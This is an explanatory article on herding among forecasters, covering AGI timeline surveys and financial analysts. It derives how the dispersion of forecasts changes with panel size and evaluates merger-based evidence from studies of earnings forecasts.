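# Herding in AI Forecasts: What the Spread of Expert Answers Can Show

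## What is herding among AI forecasters?

Forecasters herd when they report a forecast closer to the consensus of other forecasters than their own best estimate is, and anti-herd when they report one farther from the consensus. Economists have looked for both among people who forecast company earnings and national output. Experts who forecast artificial intelligence may also do either, but this is harder to determine because nobody can yet check their long-range forecasts against events. Readers therefore tend to judge these forecasts by how much the experts agree.

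Most AI forecasts are of two kinds. A timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach a stated ability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. A capability forecast predicts what AI will be able to do by a given date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked how long a task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of that year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, when the record was 1.5 hours.

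Experts make AI forecasts in several settings, which differ in how much each forecaster can see of the others' answers. In an anonymous survey like that of Grace and colleagues, respondents answer separately, though they may well have read the results of the last survey. In a repeated panel, the same people answer questions over months or years. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month and publishes the results, so panellists can look up the group's earlier answers before giving new ones. Some panels follow the Delphi method, in which organisers show members the group's answers between anonymous rounds to help them reach a consensus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies of AI futures.

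Forecasting platforms collect predictions from anyone who joins and publish a running aggregate. On Metaculus, the best known platform, the aggregate in February 2026 gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' review *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Lastly, forecasters make public statements under their own names. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, said in 2023 that he was 90% confident of human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, according to Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios. He had earlier thought it would take decades to centuries.

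### Consensus, dispersion and the reasons to move

The consensus of a panel is its mean or median forecast. Forecast dispersion is how spread out the panel's forecasts are, measured by the standard deviation or a range between percentiles. Both make sense only if everyone has answered the same question, and AI forecasts can easily fail to meet that condition. One group of researchers gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. A panel that mixed the two questions would appear to disagree widely because of the difference in wording.

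Forecasters differ because they have different evidence, which economists divide into public signals, which everyone sees, and private signals, which only one forecaster has. METR's result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new model was a public signal. It was published on 8 May 2026, three days before the Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey, so any panellist who had yet to answer could take it into account. A private signal may be secret, such as an employee's knowledge of an unreleased system, but it need not be. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, point out that people who read the same news still have different models for interpreting it, and these differences work like private signals.

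Their chapter also defines herding exactly. Public evidence puts the unknown quantity at μ, with precision ν (precision is one divided by the variance, so higher means better evidence), and a forecaster has a private signal s, with precision τ. The forecaster's best estimate is the weighted average (νμ + τs)/(ν + τ), which gives the private signal a weight of τ/(ν + τ). A forecaster who gives s less weight than this is herding, and one who gives it more is anti-herding. The public evidence μ stands in for the consensus here, since everyone's estimate gathers around it.

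Suppose three experts actually expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2060, so their mean is 2043. In one case, each reports the year halfway between their own estimate and the mean. In another, each exaggerates, reporting a year a fifth farther from the mean than their own estimate.

| | Honest estimate | Report with herding | Report with anti-herding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2030 | 2037 | 2027 |
| Expert B | 2040 | 2042 | 2039 |
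| Expert C | 2060 | 2052 | 2063 |
| Mean | 2043 | 2043 | 2043 |
| Earliest to latest | 30 years | 15 years | 36 years |

Herding has halved the spread of the forecasts without changing their mean. A reader who sees only the reported dates can't tell that the panel herded, because three people who honestly expected 2037, 2042 and 2052 would have given the same answers.

Marinovic and colleagues describe two opposing incentives that can lead forecasters to report a year they do not believe. Forecasters who want to seem well informed may shade their answers toward the established view, because an outlying forecast that turns out wrong brings bad publicity. This incentive to be near the others is called strategic complementarity. But the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of the attention, and a forecaster who is right alone does not have to split it. This incentive to be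 distinct is called strategic substitutability. Where both incentives operate, the forecaster reports honestly only if they happen to cancel. Kim, Kim and Shim (2023) test for the two incentives by checking whether the dispersion of forecasts falls or rises as forecasters are added.

### Four ways for forecasts to look alike

Strategic herding is only one of the processes that bring forecasts together, and the other three involve no gain from agreement at all.

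The simplest reason forecasts move together is shared evidence. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2001), and give the example of investors who all sell shares after interest rates rise, each reacting to the news rather than to the other sellers. AI researchers could likewise have changed their forecasts without seeing each other's answers. In a 2023 survey, they put the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey. Convergence Analysis considers this shift almost certainly due to rapid advances in AI such as ChatGPT.

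Shared evidence can produce very tight clusters. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud (2004) found that stock analysts' forecasts were much closer to each other than to actual earnings. For large American companies, the typical error was about ten times the dispersion, which they took as a strong sign of herding. Marinovic and colleagues object that honest forecasters can show the same pattern if their private signals are poor. As a rough check, their model gives honest forecasters a typical error of √((ν + τ)/τ) times their dispersion, where ν is the precision of the public evidence and τ is the precision of each person's private signal. This comes to ten when the public evidence is 99 times as precise as the private signal. That ratio is high but not implausible for people who all read the same company reports, so the factor of ten does not prove herding.

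Deference is adopting someone else's forecast because one trusts their judgement. It is often sensible. A specialist in robot vision who has never studied trends in computing power may do better to adopt the date given by someone who has, and that date is then the specialist's honest best estimate. But a reader who counts the two forecasts as two separate judgements is making a mistake. Evidence is needed to establish whom AI forecasters defer to, but Convergence Analysis suggests that members of the British public who answered a survey about AGI may have drawn on the Metaculus forecast. It calls this an information cascade, a term that economists use more narrowly.

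In economics, a cascade begins when people who act in sequence do best to ignore their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain it with a line of people facing a yes-or-no choice. Suppose the choice is whether AGI will arrive before 2040, the two answers are equally likely at the outset, and each person has private evidence that is right 55% of the time. Ann speaks first, follows her evidence and says yes. Bob can infer what Ann's evidence was. If his own also favours yes, he says yes; if it favours no, the two pieces cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says yes. Carol now knows that Ann's evidence favoured yes and that Bob's probably did, so she does best to say yes whatever her own evidence favours. Dan therefore learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after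 him.

Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that the chance a cascade has started after four people have decided is above 93%, however weak their evidence. If each person's evidence is right 55% of the time, the eventual cascade is wrong 43.4% of the time, compared with 45% for one person judging alone. A hundred experts who agree in this way are therefore barely more reliable than one, even though none of them misreports anything or gains by agreeing.

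This result depends on each person revealing only a yes or no. If Ann and Bob had explained their evidence, or stated a precise probability from which Carol could work it out, she would have added her own evidence to theirs, and the group's shared evidence would have kept growing. Similarly, an expert who says only that timelines are "short" gives later forecasters less to build on than one who publishes a full set of probabilities with reasons.

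In strategic herding, a forecaster keeps their best estimate but reports a different one. For example, an expert might privately expect AGI in 2030 but tell an audience 2037 for fear of looking foolish. An expert who does this simply because they dislike standing apart is also herding strategically, since Bikhchandani and Sharma count a preference for conformity among the reasons to imitate, alongside pay that rewards imitation. The literature on cascades uses the term more loosely, calling any group whose members all end up acting alike a herd, whatever the cause. A reader who moves between the two literatures can easily mistake evidence of one kind of herding for evidence of the other.

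Intentional and spurious herding are difficult to tell apart from outcomes alone. Bikhchandani and Sharma say that separating them in data "may even be impossible", because so many factors can influence a single decision.

### What agreement is worth

Herding affects how much a reader should learn from a survey. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, but add that in other contexts the average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate. This requires the errors to mostly cancel, as they do when people make them separately. Agreement among people who copied one another, or who relied on the same few facts, is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who judged separately.

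The size of the loss is easy to derive. Give each of n forecasters an error with variance 1, and let the errors of any two forecasters have correlation c. The variance of the sum of the errors is n, for the individual variances, plus n(n − 1)c, for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

c + (1 − c)/n

With c = 0, this variance is 1/n, so a panel of 1,000 is a thousand times as precise as one member. With c = 0.2, it is 0.2008, so the panel carries about as much information as five independent forecasters, whose average would have variance 0.2. A panel of ten carries as much information as 3.6 independent forecasters and a panel of 100 as much as 4.8, so the last 900 members add only about 0.2. No panel can carry more information than 1/c independent forecasters.

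The figure of 0.2 is an illustration, not a measurement, but the model of Marinovic and colleagues helps interpret it. In that model, even if every forecaster is honest and nobody herds, the correlation of their errors is ν/(ν + τ), the share of each forecaster's information that is public. So c = 0.2 describes honest experts who get a fifth of their information from common sources. If they get half from common sources, c is 0.5, and even a very large survey is worth only about two independent forecasters.

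Herding makes the error from shared public evidence worse when forecasters cannot see one another's answers. In the example of the three experts, herding did no harm to the mean because each expert moved toward the true average of the others' opinions. People who answer a survey at the same time have to guess that average from what is public. Suppose the public evidence favours 2040, the true date is 2060, and the private signals of a large panel scatter evenly around 2060, each as precise as the public evidence. Honest forecasters weight the two equally, so their average is 2050. If they herd and give their private signals a quarter of the weight instead of half, the average falls to 2045. The spread of their forecasts halves, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The herding panel looks more certain than the honest one, although its average is farther from the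 true date.

Marinovic and colleagues report that adding forecasters to a panel can make the consensus less informative if wanting to match one another leads forecasters to neglect their private information badly enough.

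## Why would the spread of forecasts change with panel size?

A forecaster has some control over a panel's average because their own forecast is part of it. That forecast makes up a third of the average in a panel of three, but only a thousandth in a panel of a thousand. Kim and Shim (2019) show in *Forecast Dispersion in Finite-Player Forecasting Games* that this control raises dispersion when forecasters prefer to be close to the average and lowers it when they want to be distinct. The control weakens as people join, so dispersion should fall as a panel of conformists grows and rise as a panel of contrarians grows.

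*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* (Kim, Kim and Shim, 2023) turns this into the panel-size test by treating the link as exact in both directions. A fall in dispersion then implies strategic complementarity, and a rise implies strategic substitutability. No published study appears to have applied the test to forecasts about AI. The economics index IDEAS lists only three works that cite *Forecast Dispersion in Finite-Player Forecasting Games*: two versions of the paper on analysts and a paper by Kim and Shim on information inequality.

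### Guessing what the others will guess

The game descends from Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, who took their idea from Keynes. He compared investors to entrants in a newspaper contest who win by picking the faces that most other entrants pick, so that each must guess what the others will guess. Morris and Shin imagine an infinitely large population in which each person chooses a number, a, and loses points in two ways. They lose points for being far from the truth, θ, which could be the year in which AI reaches some stated ability. They also lose points for being far from everyone else. Each person's payoff is

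−(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(L − L̄)

where L is the average squared distance between this person's number and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L over the whole population. The weight r lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting L̄ turns the second part into a contest, in which whatever one person gains by being near the crowd, others lose. Nobody in an infinite population can shift L̄, so people ignore it when they choose. Each does best to report

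a = (1 − r) × (own expectation of θ) + r × (own expectation of the average report)

Economists know the paper mainly for its policy conclusion that better public information can push a conforming population farther from the truth. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model actually supports transparency. Their dispute is about how much central banks should publish and does not affect the rule above for how people behave.

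In Kim and Shim's game the number of forecasters is finite, and each cares about accuracy and about the distance between their forecast and the average forecast. The simplest payoff of this kind has each of n forecasters minimise the expected value of

(1 − r)(a − θ)² + r(a − ā)²

where ā is the average of all n forecasts, including the forecaster's own. The weight on the average, r, must be below 1. At r = 0.5, the forecaster cares as much about being near the average as about being right, and at r = 0 only about being right. A negative r rewards distance from the average. At r = −0.5, for instance, the loss is 1.5 times the squared error minus half the squared distance from the average, so accuracy still counts for more.

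There is evidence that r can be negative in practice. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, find that professional forecasters overreact to private information and underreact to public information. This bias is absent from forecasts that are not subject to strategic incentives. Gemmi and Valchev attribute it to forecasters' wish to stand apart from one another, which corresponds to a negative r.

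Each forecaster sees a public signal y, with precision A, and a private signal s, with precision B. A and B are the ν and τ in the earlier definition of herding. The signals' errors are normally distributed and independent, and nobody has any other evidence about θ. An honest forecaster therefore reports (Ay + Bs)/(A + B).

### The pull of the average in a small panel

Let m be the average of the other n − 1 forecasts. The average of the whole panel is then a/n + ((n − 1)/n)m, and the forecaster's distance from it is

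a − ā = ((n − 1)/n)(a − m)

So a forecaster is always closer to the average of the panel than to the average of the others. Squaring this distance gives k(a − m)², where k = ((n − 1)/n)². The loss becomes

(1 − r)(a − θ)² + rk(a − m)²

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives the forecaster's best report:

a = (1 − ρ) × (own expectation of θ) + ρ × (own expectation of m), where ρ = rk/(1 − r + rk)

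This is the rule of Morris and Shin with ρ in place of r. The effective weight on the others, ρ, depends on the size of the panel, even though the forecaster's preferences, r, do not. With r = 0.5, ρ is 0.2 in a panel of two, 0.39 in a panel of five and 0.45 in a panel of ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the panel grows. Kim and Shim say that the finite number of agents weakens the strategic effect of their preferences.

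Suppose I expect AGI in 2040 and you expect it in 2050, so I am five years from our average of 2045. If I move my forecast one year toward yours, the average also moves half a year toward me, leaving me 4.5 years away. My squared distance falls from 25 to 20.25, a drop of 4.75. With a thousand other people who averaged 2050, the same move would cut my squared distance from about 100 to about 81, a drop of about 19. The error I risk by leaving my best estimate is the same in both cases, but the reward for conforming is only a quarter as large in the pair, so k is 1/4 at n = 2.

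The factor (n − 1)/n enters k twice. It enters once because the average includes the forecaster's own number, which brings the average nearer to it. It enters again because the forecaster realises that moving their number will move the average, which corresponds to the strategic manipulation that Kim and Shim describe. Someone who never thought about this manipulation, and just tried to be near the average they expected the organisers to publish, would still conform less in a small panel. But once the panel has more than a few members, their conformity would change about half as much with panel size.

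Forecasters who want to be distinct have more reason to exaggerate in a large panel. In a panel of two, a forecaster who moves one year away from the other ends up only half a year farther from their average, so there is little reason to exaggerate. In a large panel, the same move barely shifts the average, so the forecaster ends up almost a full year farther from it.

### From the pull to the spread

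A forecaster in this game has to predict the average, as in a survey that everyone answers at once. If the public signal points to 2040, her private signal points to 2060, and the two are equally precise, her best estimate is 2050. She also expects the others' private signals to average 2050, because they scatter around the truth and 2050 is her best guess at the truth.

If the others are honest, they will report halfway between the public signal and their own private signals, so she expects them to average 2045. In a large panel with r = 0.5, her best report is 2047.5, halfway between 2050 and 2045. But the others are reasoning the same way, so they will also move their forecasts toward the public signal. She should then expect an average of 2043.8 and report 2046.9. Each further round of this reasoning moves her report by less, until it settles at 2046.7. In a panel of two, her report settles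 at 2048.9.

She has ended up closer to the public signal without seeing anyone's forecast, because the public signal is the only thing she knows the others have seen. In *Conformism, Public News and Market Efficiency*, Desgranges and Rochon (2008) find the same tendency in a model of a financial market, where conformism among analysts increases the weight they give public information in their messages to traders.

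The general solution takes only a few lines. Suppose every other forecaster gives a weight of w to their private signal and 1 − w to the public one. Our forecaster's expectation of θ gives her private signal a weight of B/(A + B). Her expectation of the others' private signals is the same as her expectation of θ, so her expectation of their average report gives her private signal a weight of wB/(A + B). Her best report combines the two, and in equilibrium she uses the same weight as everyone else:

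w = (1 − ρ)B/(A + B) + ρwB/(A + B)

Solving for w gives

w = (1 − ρ)B/(A + (1 − ρ)B)

This calculation assumed that forecasters use fixed weights, which is reasonable because Morris and Shin prove that the fixed-weight equilibrium is the only one in their game. Lambert, Martini and Ostrovsky (2018) show in *Quadratic Games* that games with payoffs of this squared form nearly always have a single equilibrium with fixed weights.

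All the forecasts contain the same public signal, so they differ only through the private signals, which have a standard deviation of 1/√B. The standard deviation across forecasters is therefore w/√B. Putting the formula for ρ into w shows how this depends on the size of the panel:

w = B / (A + B + kA × r/(1 − r))

Panel size appears only in k, which rises from a quarter at n = 2 toward 1. If r is positive, the last term in the denominator is positive and grows with k, so w and the dispersion fall as the panel grows. If r is negative, both rise. If r is zero, panel size has no effect. The direction in which dispersion changes with panel size therefore indicates the sign of r, as long as A, B and r stay the same while n changes.

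The table gives the standard deviation across forecasters when both signals have a precision of 1.

| Panel size (n) | r = 0.5 (gain by agreeing) | r = 0 (honest) | r = −0.5 (gain by standing apart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.522 |
| 5 | 0.379 | 0.500 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 0.356 | 0.500 | 0.578 |
| 100 | 0.336 | 0.500 | 0.598 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.600 |

If the unit is a decade, each signal has a typical error of ten years, and honest forecasts have a standard deviation of five years. Conformists' forecasts have a standard deviation of 4.4 years in a pair and 3.3 years in a very large panel. Four fifths of this fall happens by the time the panel has ten members. Beyond a hundred members, there is almost no further fall to detect, which is a problem for AI surveys with hundreds or thousands of respondents.

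At every panel size, conformists' forecasts are less spread out than honest ones, and contrarians' forecasts are more spread out. Nobody knows what the honest spread would have been, so the test uses only the change in spread from one row to the next.

How a researcher measures dispersion can distort that change. These figures are standard deviations of the distribution from which forecasts come, and a researcher has to estimate them from a sample. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by n, as some software does, understates the spread in small panels. For honest forecasters, the typical estimate is 0.354 in a pair and 0.474 in a panel of ten, which looks like anti-herding. For the conformists in the table, the estimates are 0.314 and 0.338, so the spread seems to rise with panel size when it actually falls. Dividing by n − 1 removes this error from the variance. The gap between the lowest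 and highest forecast is a worse measure because it widens as the panel grows, whatever the forecasters' incentives. In an honest panel with normally distributed forecasts, it averages 1.1 standard deviations for two people and 3.1 for ten.

### When a forecaster's own answer is left out

The result depends on forecasters caring about their distance from an average that includes their own forecast. If they cared instead about their distance from the average of the others, the loss would be (1 − r)(a − θ)² + r(a − m)². This is the earlier loss with k equal to 1, so ρ would equal r at every panel size. The conformists in the table would then have a dispersion of 0.333 in a panel of two or two thousand.

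Satopää, Jia and Keppo (2021), in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, use a payoff of this kind. They adapt Morris and Shin's game to a finite number of experts and penalise each expert for the average squared distance between their forecast and the others'. That average equals (a − m)² plus the variance of the others' forecasts, which the expert cannot affect. The number of experts therefore does not appear in the equilibrium, and the weight on the private signal follows the formula above with r in place of ρ. Experts in this model herd, sometimes strongly, but the panel-size test would not detect it.

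In an infinite population, it makes no difference whether people want to be close to other individuals or to the average. Morris and Shin's *Web Appendix for “Social Value of Public Information”* considers a more general payoff with a separate weight on each of these distances, and only the sum of the two weights affects how people behave. Economists often treat an infinite population as a convenient idealisation of a large finite one (Iijima and Oyama, 2025). This is harmless for most purposes, but here it removes the effect that the test measures.

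The effect can also arise if a finite panel competes as Morris and Shin describe, with each forecaster wanting to be closer to the others than their colleagues are. A forecaster who moves toward the others also improves the others' scores, because they are now closer to a colleague. Taking the derivative gives the earlier formulas with (n − 2)/n in place of k. In a panel of ten, this is 0.80 and k is 0.81, so the two payoffs would produce almost the same pattern. In a pair, it is zero, because when one forecaster moves closer to the other, both get closer by the same amount. In both games, the effect depends on forecasters being able to shift the standard used to judge them.

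Whether real forecasters are compared with an average that includes their own forecast depends on who is judging. A journalist who compares an analyst's forecast with the published consensus is using an average that includes the analyst. A researcher who worries about what colleagues will think of her AGI forecast is probably comparing herself only with them. A change in dispersion as a panel grows is therefore more informative than no change, because if dispersion stays the same, the forecasters may be honest or may be herding toward one another in a way that panel size does not affect.

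### Conformity and good evidence look the same

The example of the three experts suggested that the dispersion of a single panel cannot show whether its members are herding. The same formulas show exactly why. In a very large panel, k is 1 and the weight on the private signal is

w = (1 − r)B/(A + (1 − r)B) = B/(A/(1 − r) + B)

The right-hand side is the weight that an honest forecaster would use if the public signal had a precision of A/(1 − r), which is 2A when r = 0.5. A large panel of conformists with r = 0.5 therefore has the same dispersion as a large panel of honest forecasters whose public evidence is twice as precise. Dispersion could also be low because of the quality of the private signals. Very precise private signals bring honest forecasts together near the truth, and very poor ones, like those of the stock analysts, bring them together near the public signal.

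All four large panels below have a standard deviation of 0.333, or 3.3 years if the unit is a decade. The last column gives the typical error of each panel's average forecast.

| Weight on the average (r) | Public precision (A) | Private precision (B) | Dispersion | Typical error of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3.3 years | 4.7 years |
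| 0 | 1 | 6.85 | 3.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 0 | 1 | 0.146 | 3.3 years | 8.7 years |

The most accurate consensus and the least accurate one both come from the three honest panels. The members of the least accurate panel know almost nothing beyond what is public and sensibly rely on it. Any of the four panels could produce a narrow spread of AGI dates, so a narrow spread doesn't prove either herding or expertise.

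Satopää and colleagues prove that, in their version of the game, even an unlimited number of point forecasts (single best guesses) is compatible with infinitely many combinations of herding, signal precision and the true answer. Neither adding forecasters nor having the same experts forecast several quantities reveals which combination is correct, so long as they give only point forecasts.

Varying the size of the panel is meant to get round this. Honest forecasters, however good their evidence, have the same expected dispersion in a panel of five as in a panel of fifty. Conformists do not. To see how much can be learned from the difference, it helps to turn the formula for dispersion upside down:

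1/dispersion = (A + B)/√B + k × (A/√B) × r/(1 − r)

A graph of 1/dispersion against k is a straight line whose slope has the same sign as r. For the conformists in the first table, 1/dispersion is 2 + k, and for the contrarians it is 2 − k/3. In principle, panels of two different sizes are therefore enough to tell whether the forecasters gain by agreeing with each other or by differing.

The line is not enough to tell how strongly forecasters herd, because it has only a slope and an intercept, and there are three unknowns, A, B and r. Forecasters with r = 0.4, a public precision of 0.75 and a private precision of 0.25 have the same dispersion at every panel size as the conformists in the first table, who have r = 0.5. So do forecasters with r = 0.67, the same public precision of 0.75 and a private precision of 2.25. A researcher who found a steep fall in dispersion could not conclude that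 the herding was severe without separate evidence about how good the signals were.

The slope also depends on whether the errors in forecasters' private signals are correlated. So far these errors have been independent, but people who read the same papers and use the same methods will tend to make the same mistakes. Morris and Shin solve a version of their game with two players whose private signals have correlated errors. Players who want to agree give more weight to a signal if the other player's version of it is likely to be similar, since it then helps them coordinate as well as find the truth. Extending their solution to a panel of n multiplies the term containing k by 1 − c, where c is the correlation between the errors of any two private signals. With r = 0.5 and both precisions at 1, dispersion falls by 25% between a pair and a very large panel if errors are independent, but by only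 15% if c = 0.5. The effect has the same direction, but it is harder to see in a community whose members think alike.

A more serious difficulty is that the quality of the evidence may change with panel size. At any panel size, conformists have the same dispersion as honest forecasters whose public signal has a precision of A(1 + kr/(1 − r)). With r = 0.5, this precision is 1.25A for a pair, 1.81A for a panel of ten and 1.98A for a panel of a hundred. So if honest panels of ten had public evidence 45% more precise than that of honest pairs, dispersion would fall from pairs to panels of ten just as it does among conformists. From panels of ten to panels of a hundred, a 9% increase in precision would be enough.

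More analysts follow large companies than small ones, and large companies attract more news coverage. The spread of forecasts could therefore be narrower for large companies even if no one is herding. To separate herding from the effect of news coverage, a researcher needs the number of forecasters to change while the evidence stays the same, which is why Kim, Kim and Shim studied mergers of brokerage houses.

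## What did the panel-size test find among financial analysts?

Kim, Kim and Shim report strong evidence that financial analysts have an incentive to herd, meaning that they gain by agreeing. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerage houses to test how the dispersion of analysts' earnings forecasts responds to the number of analysts. The forecasts come from the I/B/E/S database. The result held at different forecast horizons and was more pronounced for companies that few analysts covered before the merger. In the 2019 version of the paper, it also held when the test allowed for analysts publishing one after another. That matters because the game the test is based on assumes that everyone forecasts at once.

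### Why a merger helps

Like news coverage, analysts' choices about which companies to cover can mislead someone who simply compares dispersion with the number of analysts. Suppose a company's business becomes hard to predict and two of its six analysts stop covering it. The other four now disagree more because the company is harder to predict. A researcher would see dispersion rise as the panel shrank and wrongly conclude that the analysts were herding.

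When two brokerage houses merge and each has an analyst covering the same oil company, the merged house usually keeps only one of them. The oil company then loses an analyst for reasons that have nothing to do with the company itself. Under strategic complementarity, the remaining forecasts should become more dispersed.

Hong and Kacperczyk, in *Competition and Bias*, used mergers to study a different question, whether analysts become more optimistic when they have fewer competitors. They found fifteen suitable mergers between 1980 and 2005, affecting 948 stocks that both merging houses had covered. One was Paine Webber's purchase of Kidder Peabody at the end of 1994. Kidder's owner wanted to sell after a trading scandal unrelated to the prospects of the 234 stocks that both houses covered. Of Kidder's 51 analysts, 9 stayed with the merged house, 28 moved to other houses and 14 disappeared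 from the database.

A merger does not always shrink the panel, because an analyst who moves may keep covering the same company for a new employer. But Hong and Kacperczyk found that the affected stocks lost an average of about one analyst each, relative to stocks of similar size, valuation, past returns and coverage. They used this comparison to cancel out changes across the whole market.

The estimate depended heavily on the study design. In an ordinary regression, losing one analyst appeared to raise the average forecast by at most 0.02% of the share price, or one cent on a $50 share. The estimate from the mergers was 0.13%, or 6.5 cents. The researchers attribute the gap to analysts' tendency to cover companies they feel positive about.

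### How large the effect should be

The formula for dispersion predicts the low-coverage pattern that Kim, Kim and Shim found. When one of five analysts leaves, each remaining forecast's share of the average rises from 20% to 25%, which gives each analyst noticeably more control over the average. When one of 21 leaves, the share rises only from 4.8% to 5%.

The table shows how much dispersion rises when one analyst leaves. The second column uses the conformists from the earlier example, with r = 0.5 and both signals at a precision of 1. The third column gives the largest possible rise in this game, however much the analysts want to agree. The last column gives the number of affected companies a researcher would need for the rise in the second column to be twice its standard error. This calculation assumes that the companies are alike and that forecasts are normally distributed and independent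 from year to year.

| Analysts before and after | Rise with r = 0.5 | Largest possible rise | Companies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 8.6% | 78% | 450 |
| 5 to 4 | 3.0% | 14% | 1,400 |
| 10 to 9 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 9,600 |
| 21 to 20 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 85,000 |

The typical company in Hong and Kacperczyk's sample had about 21 analysts, and the fifteen mergers they studied yielded 1,656 observations. Conformity of this strength would be undetectable at a company with that many analysts, even under ideal conditions, so strong evidence from mergers would have to come mainly from companies with few analysts.

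The table also gives a check on estimates of this kind. At companies with about twenty analysts, the game can raise dispersion by at most 0.5%, so it could not explain a rise of several per cent.

Dividing by n instead of n − 1 would distort this test too, and comparison with unaffected companies would not correct the error. Dispersion would seem to fall by 3.2% when one of five analysts left, which would hide the 3.0% rise that conformity produces. Because the error makes herding harder to detect, it cannot explain the result.

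### What else a merger changes

A merger rules out the company's own circumstances as the reason the analyst left. But losing an analyst can affect the remaining forecasts for reasons unrelated to conformity.

The departed analyst's private evidence affects the expected spread of the other forecasts only if someone else saw it. Analysts publish research, which may be a good part of the public evidence about a small company that few people follow. Losing some of it makes the others rely more on their private signals, so their forecasts spread out. Suppose the analysts are honest, both precisions are 1, and the analysts' research supplies 30% of the precision of the public evidence, in equal shares. Losing one of five analysts then raises dispersion by 3.1%, almost exactly as much as conformity does in the table, while losing one of 21 raises it by 0.7%. So this explanation also predicts a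 stronger effect at companies with low coverage.

Dispersion can also fall with panel size because analysts learn from each other's forecasts. If honest analysts publish in turn, each inferring the evidence behind all earlier forecasts and adding their own, the first forecasts are poorly informed and scattered, and later ones are close together. A larger panel has a larger share of late forecasts, so its dispersion is lower even though nobody gains by agreeing. With both precisions at 1, losing one of five analysts raises dispersion by 1.2%, and losing one of 21 raises it by 1.0%.

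This kind of learning would therefore have about the same effect in small and large panels, whereas the effect of conformity is about twenty times as large with five analysts as with 21. The low-coverage pattern is evidence for conformity over learning, although a loss of public evidence could also explain it.

Which analyst leaves also matters. Suppose five analysts forecast earnings per share of $2.00, $2.05, $2.10, $2.15 and $2.40. If the one who said $2.40 leaves, the standard deviation falls by more than half. If the one who said $2.10 leaves, it rises by 14%. These changes average out over many mergers if departures are random, but departures may not be random. Hong and Kacperczyk found that the analyst at the acquired house was usually the one who left. After Paine Webber acquired Kidder, Paine Webber's analysts kept covering 74% of the shared stocks and Kidder's only 16%. If analysts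 at acquired houses tend to have more conventional views, mergers will raise dispersion whether or not anyone herds.

Hong and Kacperczyk also worried that merged houses might keep their more optimistic analysts, but they found no sign of this. When they repeated their calculation using only analysts at houses that were not merging, optimism rose almost as much, by 0.11% of the share price instead of 0.13%. In a study of dispersion, the same restriction would remove the effect of departures and exclude analysts at the merging houses who changed their forecasts because they were competing to keep their jobs.

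Even with the restriction, weaker competition would still affect the analysts who remain. Companies like optimistic forecasts, and an analyst's employer may want a company's business. Hong and Kacperczyk argue that one independent analyst can keep the others honest. Their example is Meredith Whitney, who was little known when she warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt because of its mortgage holdings. Analysts at other firms then reported the same bad news. When only a few analysts cover a company, losing one is more likely to leave it without an independent analyst.

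The increase in optimism that they measured was largest at companies with low coverage:

| Analysts before the merger | Rise in the average forecast, as a share of the share price |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.78% |
| 6 to 20 | 0.17% |
| More than 20 | 0.03% (not statistically significant) |

Dispersion would not change if every analyst became more optimistic by the same amount, but analysts have different employers and different reasons to please a company, so their optimism may rise by different amounts. Suppose the forecasts of four remaining analysts have a standard deviation of 0.75%, the average in Hong and Kacperczyk's sample. If two of them raised their forecasts by 0.62% of the share price and the other two by 0.94%, the average increase would be the 0.78% that Hong and Kacperczyk found, and dispersion would rise by about 3%. A researcher using the panel-size test would mistake this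 change in dispersion for herding.

Kim, Kim and Shim's result is good evidence that dispersion depends on the number of analysts, but weaker evidence about why. Conformity, weaker competition and the loss of public evidence would each make dispersion rise after a merger, and rise most where there were few analysts. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by measuring whether optimism, or the amount of published research, changed at the same companies.

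### Other studies of the same profession

Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, studied the same kind of forecast and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that analysts forecasting earnings on average give their private information more weight than is efficient, which is anti-herding by the definition used here. The analysts did this more when their forecast was more favourable than the consensus. Overconfidence alone would affect favourable and unfavourable forecasts equally, so this suggests that a wish to please companies may be part of the explanation.

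The two results are compatible, because the panel-size test concerns forecasters' incentives, while Chen and Jiang measured the overall weight forecasters gave their private signals. Suppose the conformists in the earlier example, with r = 0.5 and both precisions at 1, for some other reason treat their private signals as 2.5 times as precise as they are. In a very large panel, they would give those signals a weight of 0.56, above the honest weight of 0.5, so Chen and Jiang's method would class them as anti-herding. But the dispersion of their forecasts would still fall as the panel grew, so the panel-size test would class them as herding. Someone deciding whether to trust the consensus needs to know the overall weight, which the panel-size test does not measure.

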